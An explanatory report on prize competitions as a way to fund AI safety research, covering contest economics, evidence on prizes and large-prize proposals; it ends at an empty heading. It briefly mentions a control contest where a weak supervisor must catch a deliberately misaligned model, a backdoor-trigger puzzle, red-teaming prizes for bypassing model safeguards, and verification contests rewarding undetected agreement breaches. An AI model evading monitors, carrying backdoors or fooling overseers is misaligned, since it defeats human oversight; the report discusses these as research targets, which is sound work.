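# Prize competitions for AI safety work: large purses and small contests built to attract participants

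## What a prize competition is and why AI safety funders have used them

In a prize competition, a funder announces a sum of money and a rule for earning it, outsiders attempt the task at their own expense, and the funder pays only those who satisfy the rule. Governments, companies and foundations have used prize competitions to obtain spacecraft, self-driving vehicles and better film recommendations. Funders of AI safety research have tried them too, mostly on a modest scale, and some writers now propose an award of a billion dollars or more.

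AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its central branch is alignment research, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* defines as the study of how to build AI that does what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can still oversee. Other branches study how to contain a system that may not be aligned, how to understand what happens inside an AI system, and how to check what a rival is doing in its data centres.

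### Push and pull funding

Economists divide research funding into push and pull, depending on when the funder pays. With push funding, such as grants and salaries, the funder pays before the work is done. The Center for Global Development's *Case for More Pull Financing* describes this as betting on specific innovators and teams. With pull funding, the funder pays only for a result. The Market Shaping Accelerator's *The Case for Market Shaping* (2023) adds that the funder generally does not spend the money until someone has achieved the goal.

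*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, a guide for government funders by Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), illustrates push funding with a US National Science Foundation grant to Stanford for research on digital libraries. That research led to PageRank, the ranking method on which Google began. The guide's example of a pull mechanism is the Ansari XPRIZE, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable spacecraft to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks.

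Push and pull funding differ in who loses money when the work fails. If the Stanford researchers had found nothing, the National Science Foundation would have lost its money. The XPRIZE organisers owed nothing until a spacecraft flew, and each team that fell short covered its own expenses. Pull funding also lets the people doing the work choose their methods, but the funder has to define success in advance.

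Funders sometimes mix the two. NASA paid SpaceX and other companies fixed sums as they completed agreed stages in developing craft to supply the International Space Station, so the companies received some money before the craft were finished. In AI safety, the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used push funding to support a contest. Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards* records its $75,000 grant to the organisers of a contest on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI system that lets people switch it off.

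### Kinds of prize

An inducement prize is a prize that a funder announces in advance for reaching a stated goal. The win condition is the rule that decides whether an entry earns money, and the purse is the total on offer. The 2026 essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* takes the Netflix Prize as its model. Teams tried to predict how users would rate films, and the organisers measured each team's error on test data. After three years, three teams merged and won the $1 million.

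Clancy and colleagues divide these prizes into absolute and relative ones. An absolute prize goes to whoever meets a fixed technical target, as with the XPRIZE. A relative prize goes to whoever outperforms the other entrants, as when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $2 million for the fastest autonomous vehicle over a desert course. An absolute prize may never be awarded, but a relative prize usually is, even when the field is weak. Contests can also be judged, where experts read the entries and decide, or test-scored, where organisers rank the entries by a fixed test or measured result.

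A retroactive prize rewards work finished before anyone decided on the award. In *AI safety prizes*, an essay on when to use push or pull funding, Delaney suggests regular best-paper awards for safety research at the main AI conferences. A commenter on the essay outlined a far more elaborate scheme, in which juries would review each of ten years, starting around 2027, ten times, at intervals of one to ten years. Each time, they would give $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well in the year under review, for a total of a hundred awards, or $1 billion. Such a scheme can change what people do only if they expect it when choosing their work, so the funder would still have to announce it early.

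A bounty is a standing offer of payment for a specified kind of result, often to each person who delivers one. Software companies pay bounties for reports of security flaws.

In a puzzle contest, the organiser constructs a problem and already knows the answer, which makes entries easy to check. For instance, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out which input triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they had trained into a language model. Because the organiser doesn't need the answer, the prize money has to buy something else, such as a new method or the attention of capable people.

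An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a set quantity of a product if someone develops it. Donors used one worth $1.5 billion to subsidise future purchases of pneumococcal vaccine. It suits products that a funder wants in bulk, but does little for research that produces ideas, such as a proof, which only needs to be bought once.

Purses in this field differ by several orders of magnitude. In this report, a large prize has a purse of $1 million or more, a small prize has one of $100,000 or less, and mid-sized prizes fall in between. By this definition, the Netflix Prize was only just large and the Jane Street contest was small. The categories are based on the money offered, which can differ greatly from the money paid. An absolute prize with a large purse still counts as large if nobody wins it, even though its funder may spend very little.

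### When a prize has the advantage over a grant

Delaney says prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, a valid solution is easy to verify, and the funder wants publicity and can get it.

If a funder could tell in advance who would succeed, it could simply pay that person. Often it can't, partly because applicants know things about their own ability that they can't credibly show. Clancy and colleagues reach the same conclusion from contract theory. They argue that picking people directly makes sense when there is a pool of capable people and when track records, proposals or peer review reliably identify the best of them. A grant is then cheaper than a prize, because the funder need not compensate anyone for the risk of losing, fewer teams duplicate each other's work, and someone can coordinate them. When those signals are unreliable, an open prize lets people select themselves,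 because those who rate their own chances highly will enter.

Verification matters because a vague promise is easy to break. A funder that offers money for "work to improve pandemic preparedness" can always claim that a result fell short, and a court would struggle to rule otherwise. Researchers who foresee this put in less effort, which economists call the hold-up problem. Clancy and colleagues contrast this wording with a target such as a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus, which would make it much harder for the funder to avoid paying. Even a precise target doesn't help if it is too broad, since entrants may then meet the terms without serving the purpose. Delaney gives mathematics as an example of a field where checking an answer is far easier than finding one.

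People deciding whether to enter a prize competition consider the reputation they might gain as well as the money, so a well-publicized prize can draw more effort than its cash value alone would. Delaney notes that this publicity also makes prizes a poor choice for sensitive subjects.

The type of prize a funder can offer also depends on how much it can specify, since an absolute prize requires a description of the solution and a relative prize requires only a description of the problem. Clancy and colleagues give the example of AI safety, where a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks but be unable to say what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. In their scheme, this rules out an absolute prize. They consider a relative prize the natural choice if the funder also cannot identify the best researchers, and favour research contracts and managed research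 programmes if it can. They treat these rankings as a starting point because, in practice, the answers to such questions are matters of degree.

### Which AI safety problems meet the conditions

Delaney judges that few branches of the field suit prizes well, and that the fit depends mainly on how easily results can be checked. The best candidate is compute verification, meaning hardware and methods that let outsiders confirm what AI chips are doing. Engineers can describe the required device in detail. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed refitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A funder could offer a prize for a prototype that meets cost and quality targets, or an advance market commitment for a set number of devices.

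AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, falls somewhere in the middle. Delaney imagines a contest to build a supervisor from a weak model. The supervisor would have to flag malicious actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned model, with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget. Some work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also be checked clearly, as the Jane Street contest showed. But a prize tied to a particular interpretability tool could outlast researchers' interest in it. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into readable features, lost favour quickly.

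Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical win condition for alignment itself, so prizes for it would have to rely on expert opinion. Prizes of any kind seem to Delaney a poor fit for policy research, because judging whether a policy idea is good is harder than coming up with one.

A reader of *Pulling on AI safety with money* raised a more awkward objection. Many alignment problems have no robust measure for grading a solution, and where a good one exists, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem by itself. If so, the problems best suited to prizes are also the ones for which funders least need outside people. The author replied that AI systems are good at raising a score in small steps, and worst at problems where the goal is explicit but the way to reach it is unknown. But the essay's main example of a prize target, formal verification (mathematically proving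 that a model has some desired property), also looks vulnerable to automation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* bases its research plan on the claim that leading AI systems can now make real progress in theory, where there are more sources of ground truth to check them against.

### Grants as a yardstick

Prizes for AI safety work now compete with a large and growing supply of grants. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with backing from other governments, companies and foundations. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. The institute worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans and budgets, then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. About 60 projects received a total of over £27 million. The grants were £50,000 to £1 million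 each, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, and averaged around £450,000.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, which OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives as $7.5 million; at that exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second round for summer 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

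The largest single grant went to Resolution, then a month-old nonprofit for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to it in July 2026. Resolution will receive $108 million as a base and a further $52 million depending on its hiring and its need for computing power. Even the conditional part is push funding, because it depends on what Resolution puts into the research and not on what it discovers. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

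Most prizes are small compared with these sums. The Resolution grant is 3,200 times the Jane Street purse, and the biggest awards from the Alignment Project exceed the $1 million at which a prize counts as large. The British programme also weakens one common argument for prizes, since its open call for proposals reached hundreds of institutions. But its applicants had to submit only a proposal, while prize entrants usually have to do the work first.

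Funders still have reasons to consider prizes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026. Staff time is now the main limit on its work. Across the field, the 2026 estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to nearly $1.8 billion, though many are its author's best guesses and there is some double counting. A contest scored by a test saves a funder much of the work of choosing whom to back. In a judged contest, experts do that work at the end, and they are scarce too, though Delaney hopes that advanced AI will eventually help read the entries.

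Delaney also points out that prize money can stay invested until someone wins it, and may more than double by then. A commenter replied that this helps only if the funder expects better returns than the entrants do, since entrants who could double their own money in that time will value the later prize at half as much as the same sum today.

Funders have also used small contests to collect ideas cheaply. According to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell each spent about $100,000 on a contest and received 150 and 49 good submissions respectively.

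### The purse or the problem

The same essay proposes far larger sums. Its author wants a cheap way to make the theft of AI models less likely, but admits to having no idea which researchers to fund. The essay argues that billions of dollars in prizes would achieve this without anyone having to know whom to fund. Investors would back promising contestants in return for a share of the winnings, and the money would attract talent that no grant-maker could have found, including founders who have never worked on safety.

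Others expect an interesting problem to attract participants. Delaney thinks any AI safety prize needs good publicity, and that fun or interesting problems generate it, citing the Jane Street contest as an example. Delaney would also welcome famous endorsers and half-jokingly suggests a $1 billion award. In a stronger version of this view, people enter because they enjoy the puzzle, and $50,000 is enough to get them started.

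## How prize money, entry cost and the number of rivals affect effort

Economists have a standard model of how much effort people put into competing for a prize, and it can represent both a larger purse and a more enjoyable problem. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces this line of work to Tullock's 1967 research on rent-seeking, the effort people spend on capturing wealth that already exists. The model's main assumption is that a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort, so someone who does a tenth of the work has a one-in-ten chance of the prize.

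### The standard contest model

Suppose n equally able people compete for a purse of V, which goes to a single winner. Each pays an entry cost of F and then decides how much further effort to put in, measured in dollars. If one entrant spends x and the others together spend Y, that entrant's expected profit is

V · x/(x + Y) − x − F

The entrant should keep spending as long as another dollar of effort adds more than a dollar to the expected winnings. An extra dollar adds VY/(x + Y)², so the entrant stops when this equals 1. Equally able entrants all end up spending the same amount, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x. Substituting this into the condition gives

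x = V(n − 1)/n²

Each entrant wins with probability 1/n and so expects winnings of V/n. Subtracting x leaves V/n², which is also what the more general formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives for this case. The expected profit after the entry cost is therefore V/n² − F. People keep joining while this is positive, so entry stops at about

n = √(V/F)

The number of entrants grows with the square root of the purse divided by the entry cost, so a funder can double it either by quadrupling the purse or by cutting the entry cost to a quarter. The two changes have very different effects on how much work people do.

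For example, with a purse of $50,000, the same as in the Jane Street contest, and an entry cost of $500, ten people enter and each spends $4,500 on effort, for a total of $45,000. Their entry costs add $5,000, so their combined spending equals the prize.

If the funder raises the purse a hundredfold, to $5 million, 100 people enter and each spends $49,500. Total effort is then $4.95 million, 110 times as much as before.

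Suppose the funder keeps the purse at $50,000 and cuts the net entry cost to $5. The organiser might supply ready-made software and data, or the first steps might be so enjoyable that people hardly mind the time. Again 100 people enter, but each spends only $495 on effort. Total effort is $49,500, 10% more than in the original contest. An organiser who judged success by the number of entrants would rate this contest as highly as the one with the $5 million purse, even though this one produced a hundredth of the work.

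### When the work itself is enjoyable

People may also enjoy a good problem all the way through, which lowers the net cost of every hour they work. Suppose entrants value their time at $50 an hour. In the original contest, each entrant spends ten hours preparing, an entry cost of $500, and then works for another 90 hours. If they enjoy the work so much that they would pay $37.50 an hour to do it, the net cost of an hour falls to $12.50 and the entry cost falls to $125. Twenty people now enter, and each works for 190 hours after preparing. Total work after preparation rises from 900 hours to 3,800.

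| Contest | Purse | Net cost of an hour | Entry cost | Entrants | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $50,000 | $50 | $500 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Purse 100 times larger | $5 million | $50 | $500 | 100 | 990 | 99,000 |
| Easier entry only | $50,000 | $50 | $5 | 100 | 9.9 | 990 |
| Every hour more enjoyable | $50,000 | $12.50 | $125 | 20 | 190 | 3,800 |

A purse of $200,000 for a task that nobody enjoyed would also attract 20 people for 190 hours each. When the entry cost is time, the hours people work depend only on the ratio of the purse to the net cost of an hour. Cutting that cost to a quarter therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the purse. *Search Contests* (2026) models a contest as a series of attempts to find a good solution. In that model, the expected total number of attempts similarly equals the purse divided by the cost of an attempt, however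 many people take part.

Enjoyment can thus do much more than attract entrants, but it would have to be extraordinary to replace a very large purse. To get as much work from $50,000 as from $5 million, the organiser would need a problem enjoyable enough to cut an entrant's net cost per hour to 50 cents for all 990 hours that each entrant works, about half a working year. Enjoyment probably fades well before that. If the first 20 hours are fun and the next hundred are a chore, a small contest gets the 20 hours almost free from everyone who hears about it, but only the prize can pay for the rest. A small contest would therefore suit a puzzle that people can solve in a weekend better than a research question that takes months.

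Money also has diminishing returns if each extra hour is harder to spare than the last, as it is for someone with a job and a family. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that when the cost of effort rises as a power γ of the effort, n entrants together spend a fraction (1/γ)(n − 1)/n of the purse. If cost rises with the square of effort (γ = 2), ten entrants spend 45% of the purse, compared with 90% if cost rises in proportion to effort. With γ = 2, a purse 100 times larger would get only ten times as many hours from each entrant.

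### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people don't mind risk. In the $5 million contest, each entrant gives up about $50,000 worth of time for a 1% chance of winning. Few people can afford that gamble, so the model probably overstates how much individuals would respond to a very large purse. *Pulling on AI safety with money* relies on investors to carry this risk for entrants.

The model also assumes that all entrants have equal ability. In practice, a beginner who sees strong rivals may not enter, and a strong entrant who sees only beginners may put in less effort.

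The model also omits reputation, which makes one of its predictions wrong. It predicts that entrants together never spend more than the purse, but in real contests they often do. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) collected several examples in *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, a review for the research group Rethink Priorities. The $10 million Ansari XPRIZE drew at least $100 million in private money, and a $2 million prize for lunar landers drew $20 million. The reviewers had not checked these figures and suspected that researchers study successful prizes more often than failures. They guessed that an average prize of $100,000 or more attracts between 2 and 10 times its cash value.

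One way to fit this into the model is to let V include everything the winner gains. Suppose winning a $50,000 contest is worth another $450,000 in reputation and later business. V is then $500,000, and doubling the cash raises it by only 10%, which increases the number of entrants by about 5%. Even multiplying the cash by 100 would only slightly more than triple the number of entrants, if the other gains stayed the same. A bigger purse might also bring more fame, but when the consultancy McKinsey compared the cash value of prizes with how often they appeared online, it found only a weak correlation.

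### One prize or several

In 1902 Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between a first and a second prize. He proposed a ratio of three to one, but did not say what the organiser wanted to achieve. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, answered the question for an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible. In their model, contestants differ in ability and know only their own. Whoever puts in the most effort always wins, whereas in Tullock's model more effort only improves the odds.

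The organiser should put all the money into one prize if each extra hour of work burdens entrants no more than the one before. If each hour is a greater burden than the last, several prizes may be better.

In Moldovanu and Sela's 2000 draft, a larger first prize makes everyone work harder, especially the most able, who are the most likely to win it. A larger second prize encourages people of low or middling ability, but the most able ease off because they lose less by coming second. If each extra hour of work is as hard as the last, or easier, the effort lost at the top always outweighs the effort gained lower down. If each extra hour is harder than the last, the gain can outweigh the loss, because the most able are already working hours that are very hard for them and so respond less to a change in the first prize. The draft gives the example of an exam that most students would not study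 for because the top student gets an A and everyone else fails.

Long research projects probably have rising costs, which would favour several prizes. But contestants can also choose between a safe idea and a long shot. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) found that when contestants control their risk as well as their effort, a single prize produces the most effort under a wide variety of cost functions, including many with rising costs.

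The experiments favour a single prize for a one-off contest. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a field experiment by Graff Zivin and Lyons in which 184 people took part in a software contest with a purse of up to $15,000. Giving everything to the winner produced more novel work than spreading the money. Hofstetter and colleagues found the same in an online experiment and in data from 260 contests on an innovation platform. They also found that people who won nothing in one contest put less effort into the next and produced less innovative work. A funder that plans to run contests every year, or hopes that the losers will stay in the field, therefore has a reason to offer several prizes.

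### When more rivals help

In the Tullock model, each person works less when more people enter. For a $50,000 prize, two entrants would spend $12,500 each, while 100 would spend $495 each. Economists in the 1990s concluded from similar models that organisers of research contests should restrict entry, perhaps to two contestants.

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, pointed out that an organiser looking for an innovation usually cares only about the best entry. A research department would prefer one outstanding idea and 100 bad ones to 101 good ones, whereas a sales manager would rather have 101 good salespeople than one star and 100 poor ones. In their model, the quality of an entry therefore depends on expertise and luck as well as effort. Expertise and effort decide the result in routine engineering. Luck matters in design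 contests because entrants cannot predict the organiser's taste, and in trial-and-error research because nobody knows whether an approach works until someone tries it. Each extra entrant reduces everyone's effort but also adds another chance of an exceptional result, which sometimes outweighs the loss. The organiser can recover some of the lost effort by tying the size of the award to the quality of the solution.

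*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested these ideas with data from TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. Every week or two, hundreds of programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, which automated tests then scored. TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly with others in the same room. Almost every room held at least 15, and the exact number depended largely on chance because some people signed up but didn't appear. Different rooms received the same problem, so the researchers could use 9,661 observations, covering 645 problems, to compare how people performed on the same problem with more or fewer rivals.

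Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room, typically 283, by about 5 points. The top score fell by less than a point overall, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Each extra rival lowered the top score by about 5.5 points on problems from a single area, such as simple mathematics, where programmers could use a standard method. On problems that combined several areas, each extra rival raised the top score by about 2 points, though the estimates behind this figure have wide margins of error.

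These contests were so short that working harder mostly meant concentrating harder. Someone entering a research contest can spend a weekend or a year on it, so having many rivals might discourage effort much more. Still, many open questions in alignment have no standard method. This makes them more like TopCoder's mixed problems, which is a reason to leave entry open. In a judged contest, the organiser also has to weigh the chance of a better winning entry against the work of reading all the others.

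Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 programming contests with random assignment. Most contestants performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. If a funder needs only one excellent answer, the effect on the most skilled may matter more than the effect on the average entrant.

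### Cash, prestige and enjoyment

Psychologists have long suspected that payment can make people less willing to do something they would have done anyway. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this in a set of experiments in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*. In one, described by the blog Healthcare Economist, University of Haifa students answered 50 IQ test questions. All of them received 60 shekels for attending, when a dollar bought 3.5 shekels. One group received nothing more, and the others received an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer.

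Students who earned 0.1 shekels per answer did worse than those who earned nothing extra. The groups paid 1 and 3 shekels per answer did best, with almost identical averages. Decision Science News quotes a later analysis in which the median student answered 24 questions correctly for 0.1 shekels each and 37 for 1 shekel each. Scores also varied widely within each group. Among students paid 1 shekel per answer, for example, a quarter scored 28 or less and a quarter scored 41 or more.

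This is a reason to avoid token payments, such as a few dollars per submission. It is weaker evidence against small prizes, because $50,000 is a lot of money to the winner. The students also had no rivals and could not gain a reputation by doing well.

TopCoder is a closer comparison. Only about a third of its algorithm contests offered cash, and its executives told Boudreau and colleagues that they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without it. Adding rivals also had much the same effect whether or not a contest offered cash. But the contests without cash still offered something valuable besides enjoyment to people looking for work, because TopCoder published everyone's results and ratings, and companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get a rating.

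The best historical evidence on prestige comes from the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which offered both medals and money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the competitions held from 1839 to 1939, which drew 15,000 entries and gave nearly 2,000 awards. In one of their analyses, an additional medal was associated with an 8% increase in patents. Kudymowa and colleagues count the study among those that found medals to be a stronger incentive than money. They believe the prizes had a positive effect but doubt that findings about farm machinery in Victorian England generalize well to modern prizes for other technologies.

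Kay studied why teams entered the Google Lunar X Prize, a contest to land a privately funded robot on the Moon. The study drew on observation, interviews, questionnaires and documents, and also examined two earlier space prizes. Teams entered mainly for visibility, prestige, the chance to help develop the technology, and its potential market value. They cared less about the prize money, although it helped publicize the contest. These findings rest partly on the teams' own accounts, and people may understate how much money motivates them. Kay also concluded that larger rewards had a larger effect on innovation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the purse hardly matters.

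Awards for past work can also change what other people study. Jin, Ma and Uzzi compared scientific topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics whose researchers had not, using 405 prizes and about 11,000 topics. In the five to ten years after a prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more publications and 37% more newcomers. Kudymowa and colleagues list this study among those in which prizes with money had more effect than prizes without it. Their list also includes a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani with more than 500 software developers.

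After weighing six studies of money and other incentives, Kudymowa and colleagues concluded that prestige usually matters more than cash. With relatively low confidence, they recommended that organisers offer money only as far as it makes a prize more prestigious and visible. Prestige also costs money to create. Jim English, whom McKinsey interviewed about prizes, estimated that a $50,000 prize can cost $500,000 or more to run, including publicity, nominations and administration.

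The economic historian Zorina Khan doubts that prizes attract the right people. Khan studied prizes in Britain, France and the United States, including the institutions that offered them in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Judges were often inconsistent, and the institutions never awarded most of the prizes they offered. Inventors with valuable ideas tended to patent and sell them, while people with poor inventions applied for prizes. Khan also counts the losers' efforts as a cost to society. In the worked example with ten entrants, the nine losers spend a total of $45,000 on effort and entry costs.

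Kudymowa and colleagues reply that the losers may learn something useful or find a market for what they built, and that a prize makes more sense where no market rewards the work. Much AI safety research has no such market, so competition from patents matters less. However, well-paid jobs at AI companies could have the same effect as patents, leaving the contest to people without a better offer.

The studies conflict most with the Tullock model over very large purses. In the model, a tenfold increase in the purse more than triples the number of entrants and multiplies total effort by more than ten. In a quick Rethink Priorities assessment of a possible alignment prize, the author guessed that a reasonably successful one would attract about 175,000 hours of research. The author would be surprised if a well-run $1 billion prize drew many more submissions than a $100 million one. The experiments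 on prize design that Kudymowa and colleagues reviewed were mostly small and offered modest rewards, so they provide little evidence on either prediction.

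## The argument for very large prizes and the incentives they create

The idea of a billion-dollar prize for alignment goes back at least to February 2022, when Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, asked which alignment result or product would deserve one. This was one of eleven questions in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2022) that he hoped other people would work on. He was not offering the money, but he thought funders would gladly pay for such a prize if someone designed it well.

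### Karnofsky's billion-dollar question

The post's appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, gives three reasons a result might deserve the prize, any one of which would be enough. The result could change many people's minds about how hard alignment is, or it could improve the odds that very advanced AI is aligned. Or trying to reach it could lead many researchers to do more relevant and valuable work, in which case the prize could succeed even if nobody won it.

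Karnofsky chose the sum to illustrate how much a good target might be worth and attached no special importance to the figure. The difficulty was finding such a target, and he admitted that he could not easily describe even an imaginary experiment that would convince him an AI system was safe. He suggested that researchers write down a naive proposal, explain in detail what is wrong with it, and try again.

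Karnofsky's example of a naive proposal was to train a language model to give answers that people find helpful, honest and harmless after a quick look, and then have others check the answers more carefully. If the careful readers also approved, this would be some evidence that the model had not merely learned to fool hurried readers. He did not expect a first attempt like this to work.

Karnofsky also believed that very little alignment research was both aimed at the hardest parts of the problem and straightforward enough for newcomers to join. A billion-dollar prize needs a task with both properties, because outsiders can't work on a task they don't understand, and an easy task may have little to do with the danger. He knew of fewer than ten people, even counting those who did it part-time, who were comparing approaches to alignment to find the most valuable.

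### The Rethink Priorities estimate

Later in 2022, a junior researcher at Rethink Priorities spent about 16 hours investigating whether the group should help set up a large alignment prize. The researcher was mildly excited about it, but only if the organisers did it especially well. The investigation includes a rare attempt to estimate how much research such a prize would buy.

The estimate starts from the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million each that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 for solving famous mathematical problems. One of these problems is P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Superlinear, a group interested in prizes, estimated that people had spent a million hours on it. The author multiplied this by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years, or 350,000 hours a year.

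The author then guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract half a year's worth of that attention, which is one fortieth of the total:

7,000,000 / 40 = 175,000 hours

Dividing $1 billion by 175,000 hours gives about $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize would cost about $570 an hour if it attracted as much work, and about $710 if it attracted 80% as much. The author also considered a much better outcome, with a 5% probability, in which the prize attracted a quarter as much work as the Millennium Prizes.

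| Outcome | Hours of research | Cost per hour at $1 billion | Cost per hour at $100 million | Cost per full-time year at $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably successful | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 | $1.1 million |
| Very successful | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 | $114,000 |

The last column uses the author's figure of 2,000 working hours in a year. The smaller prize costs about as much as an ordinary salary only in the very successful case. The author recognised that a funder could instead offer very large salaries, which would secure nearly full-time work, whereas a prize might get ten hours of someone's spare time.

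The Millennium Prizes are a poor baseline for this calculation. Multiplying by seven assumes that the other problems received as much effort as P versus NP. Mathematicians were also working on some of the problems long before the prizes existed; the Riemann hypothesis, for example, dates from 1859. On the author's figures, $7 million in prizes corresponds to 7 million hours of work, or a dollar an hour. Mathematicians don't work for a dollar an hour, so something other than the prize money must explain most of the effort.

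Oliver Zhang, who advised the author, pointed to the prestige of the Millennium problems among mathematicians. The author later wrote that this lowered the estimate, but did not work out by how much. The author also wrote that existing contests in alignment or machine learning would have been a better starting point.

The figure of one fortieth is a guess, and the cost per hour depends directly on it. If the true fraction were one four-hundredth, an hour of work would cost $57,000 with a $1 billion prize. The contest model in the previous section predicts up to 20 million hours of work for $1 billion if entrants value their time at $50 an hour, which is more than 100 times the author's estimate. There is too little evidence to choose between the two estimates, so neither is a sound basis for spending $1 billion.

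The author believes that $100 million would attract about as much work as $1 billion, which is a reason to offer the smaller sum and perhaps far less than that. The author asked at what prize size extra money stops attracting more interest, but had no data to answer the question.

The estimate values an hour of a newcomer's time almost as highly as an hour of an existing alignment researcher's. The author expected a well-designed prize to attract brilliant people from other fields, and a small minority of researchers to produce most of the valuable ideas. Marie Buhl, a colleague, doubted that the people most attracted by money would be the best researchers, since established computer scientists already earn well. Buhl also pointed out that a prize that mainly drew existing alignment researchers would only move them from one problem to another. If half of the 175,000 hours came from existing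 alignment researchers, each additional hour of alignment research would cost twice as much.

The calculation also assumes that the funder pays the whole purse, but an absolute prize may never be won. If the chance of a winner were 10%, the expected cost of a $1 billion prize would be $570 an hour instead of $5,700, plus the expense of running the contest. The author also observed that if someone did solve a problem worth a billion dollars, the price would be fair however few hours it took. The cost per hour is therefore more useful for judging a relative prize, which a funder almost always pays. However, the author warned that an unpaid prize could harm the reputation of a young field.

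The author estimated, with 70% confidence, that a large prize programme would cost between $10 million and $2 billion in total. Someone the author consulted thought that several $10 million contests would do better than one $100 million contest, because theorists, machine-learning engineers, mathematicians and philosophers respond to different problems.

### The proposals of 2026

Large prizes attracted new interest in 2026, when advocates expected employees and founders of AI companies to give away much more money. *Pulling on AI safety with money* called for billions of dollars in prizes and proposed spending the first few million on choosing targets. A contest would collect ideas, and experts would divide play money among the ideas to show how much they valued each. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would check whether a prize contract could work. As an example, the essay priced automated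 circuit tracing (software that finds which parts of a model produce a given behaviour) at $1.2 billion.

Another advocate argued for prizes because grant-makers are scarce. Somebody has to assess each grant, so a foundation that wants to give away ten times as much needs many more staff, but it can make a prize ten times larger without assessing ten times as many people. This advocate proposed a safety prize of at least $100 million, an advance market commitment for products such as auditing tools, and a continuing series of bounties worth $50,000 to $500,000 each.

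Prizes save this labour only when the answers are easy to check. Karnofsky expected organisers to have a lot of work defining the target, promoting the prize, guiding entrants and judging their entries. Austin, a reader who replied to Delaney, argued that advocates underestimate the effort of finding entrants, which includes approaching people individually, making it easy to take part and giving fast feedback. Austin thought a large purse mattered little, and said that the book review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding talented writers, while Open Philanthropy's much better-paid contests for new causes and criticism had been less impressive. Austin liked the idea of a Nobel Prize for AI safety, with prestige as the main reward. Another reader, Chris Leong, replied that money can help create that prestige.

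Delaney considered a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment. A diverse panel of safety researchers would award it only if they were highly certain of the solution. But Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps and so doubts that a single prize at the end is the best approach.

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended prizes for a narrower purpose. It wants the US government, AI companies and donors to form a consortium to develop verification technology, which would let rival companies or countries check each other's compliance with agreements about AI. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead the competitions, and donors would provide money for them. US law already allows federal agencies to run prizes with private funds.

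IFP proposes two kinds of competition. The simpler one is an inducement prize for solving a well-defined problem, with no funding or equipment provided beforehand. The other is a grand challenge for a few teams, such as companies or national AI institutes. Experts would choose the most promising designs, and each team would receive a research budget and a small computing cluster. The teams would then make mock agreements, for example to run existing models but not train new ones. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

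The purses that funders announced in autumn 2026 were much smaller than those proposed. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 for ways to get past the safeguards on leading companies' models. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers a first prize of $20,000 for research on how AI systems treat one another. In the neighbouring field of biosecurity, the US Department of Homeland Security offered up to $999,990 for software that detects biological threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*.

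### Meeting the wording but not the purpose

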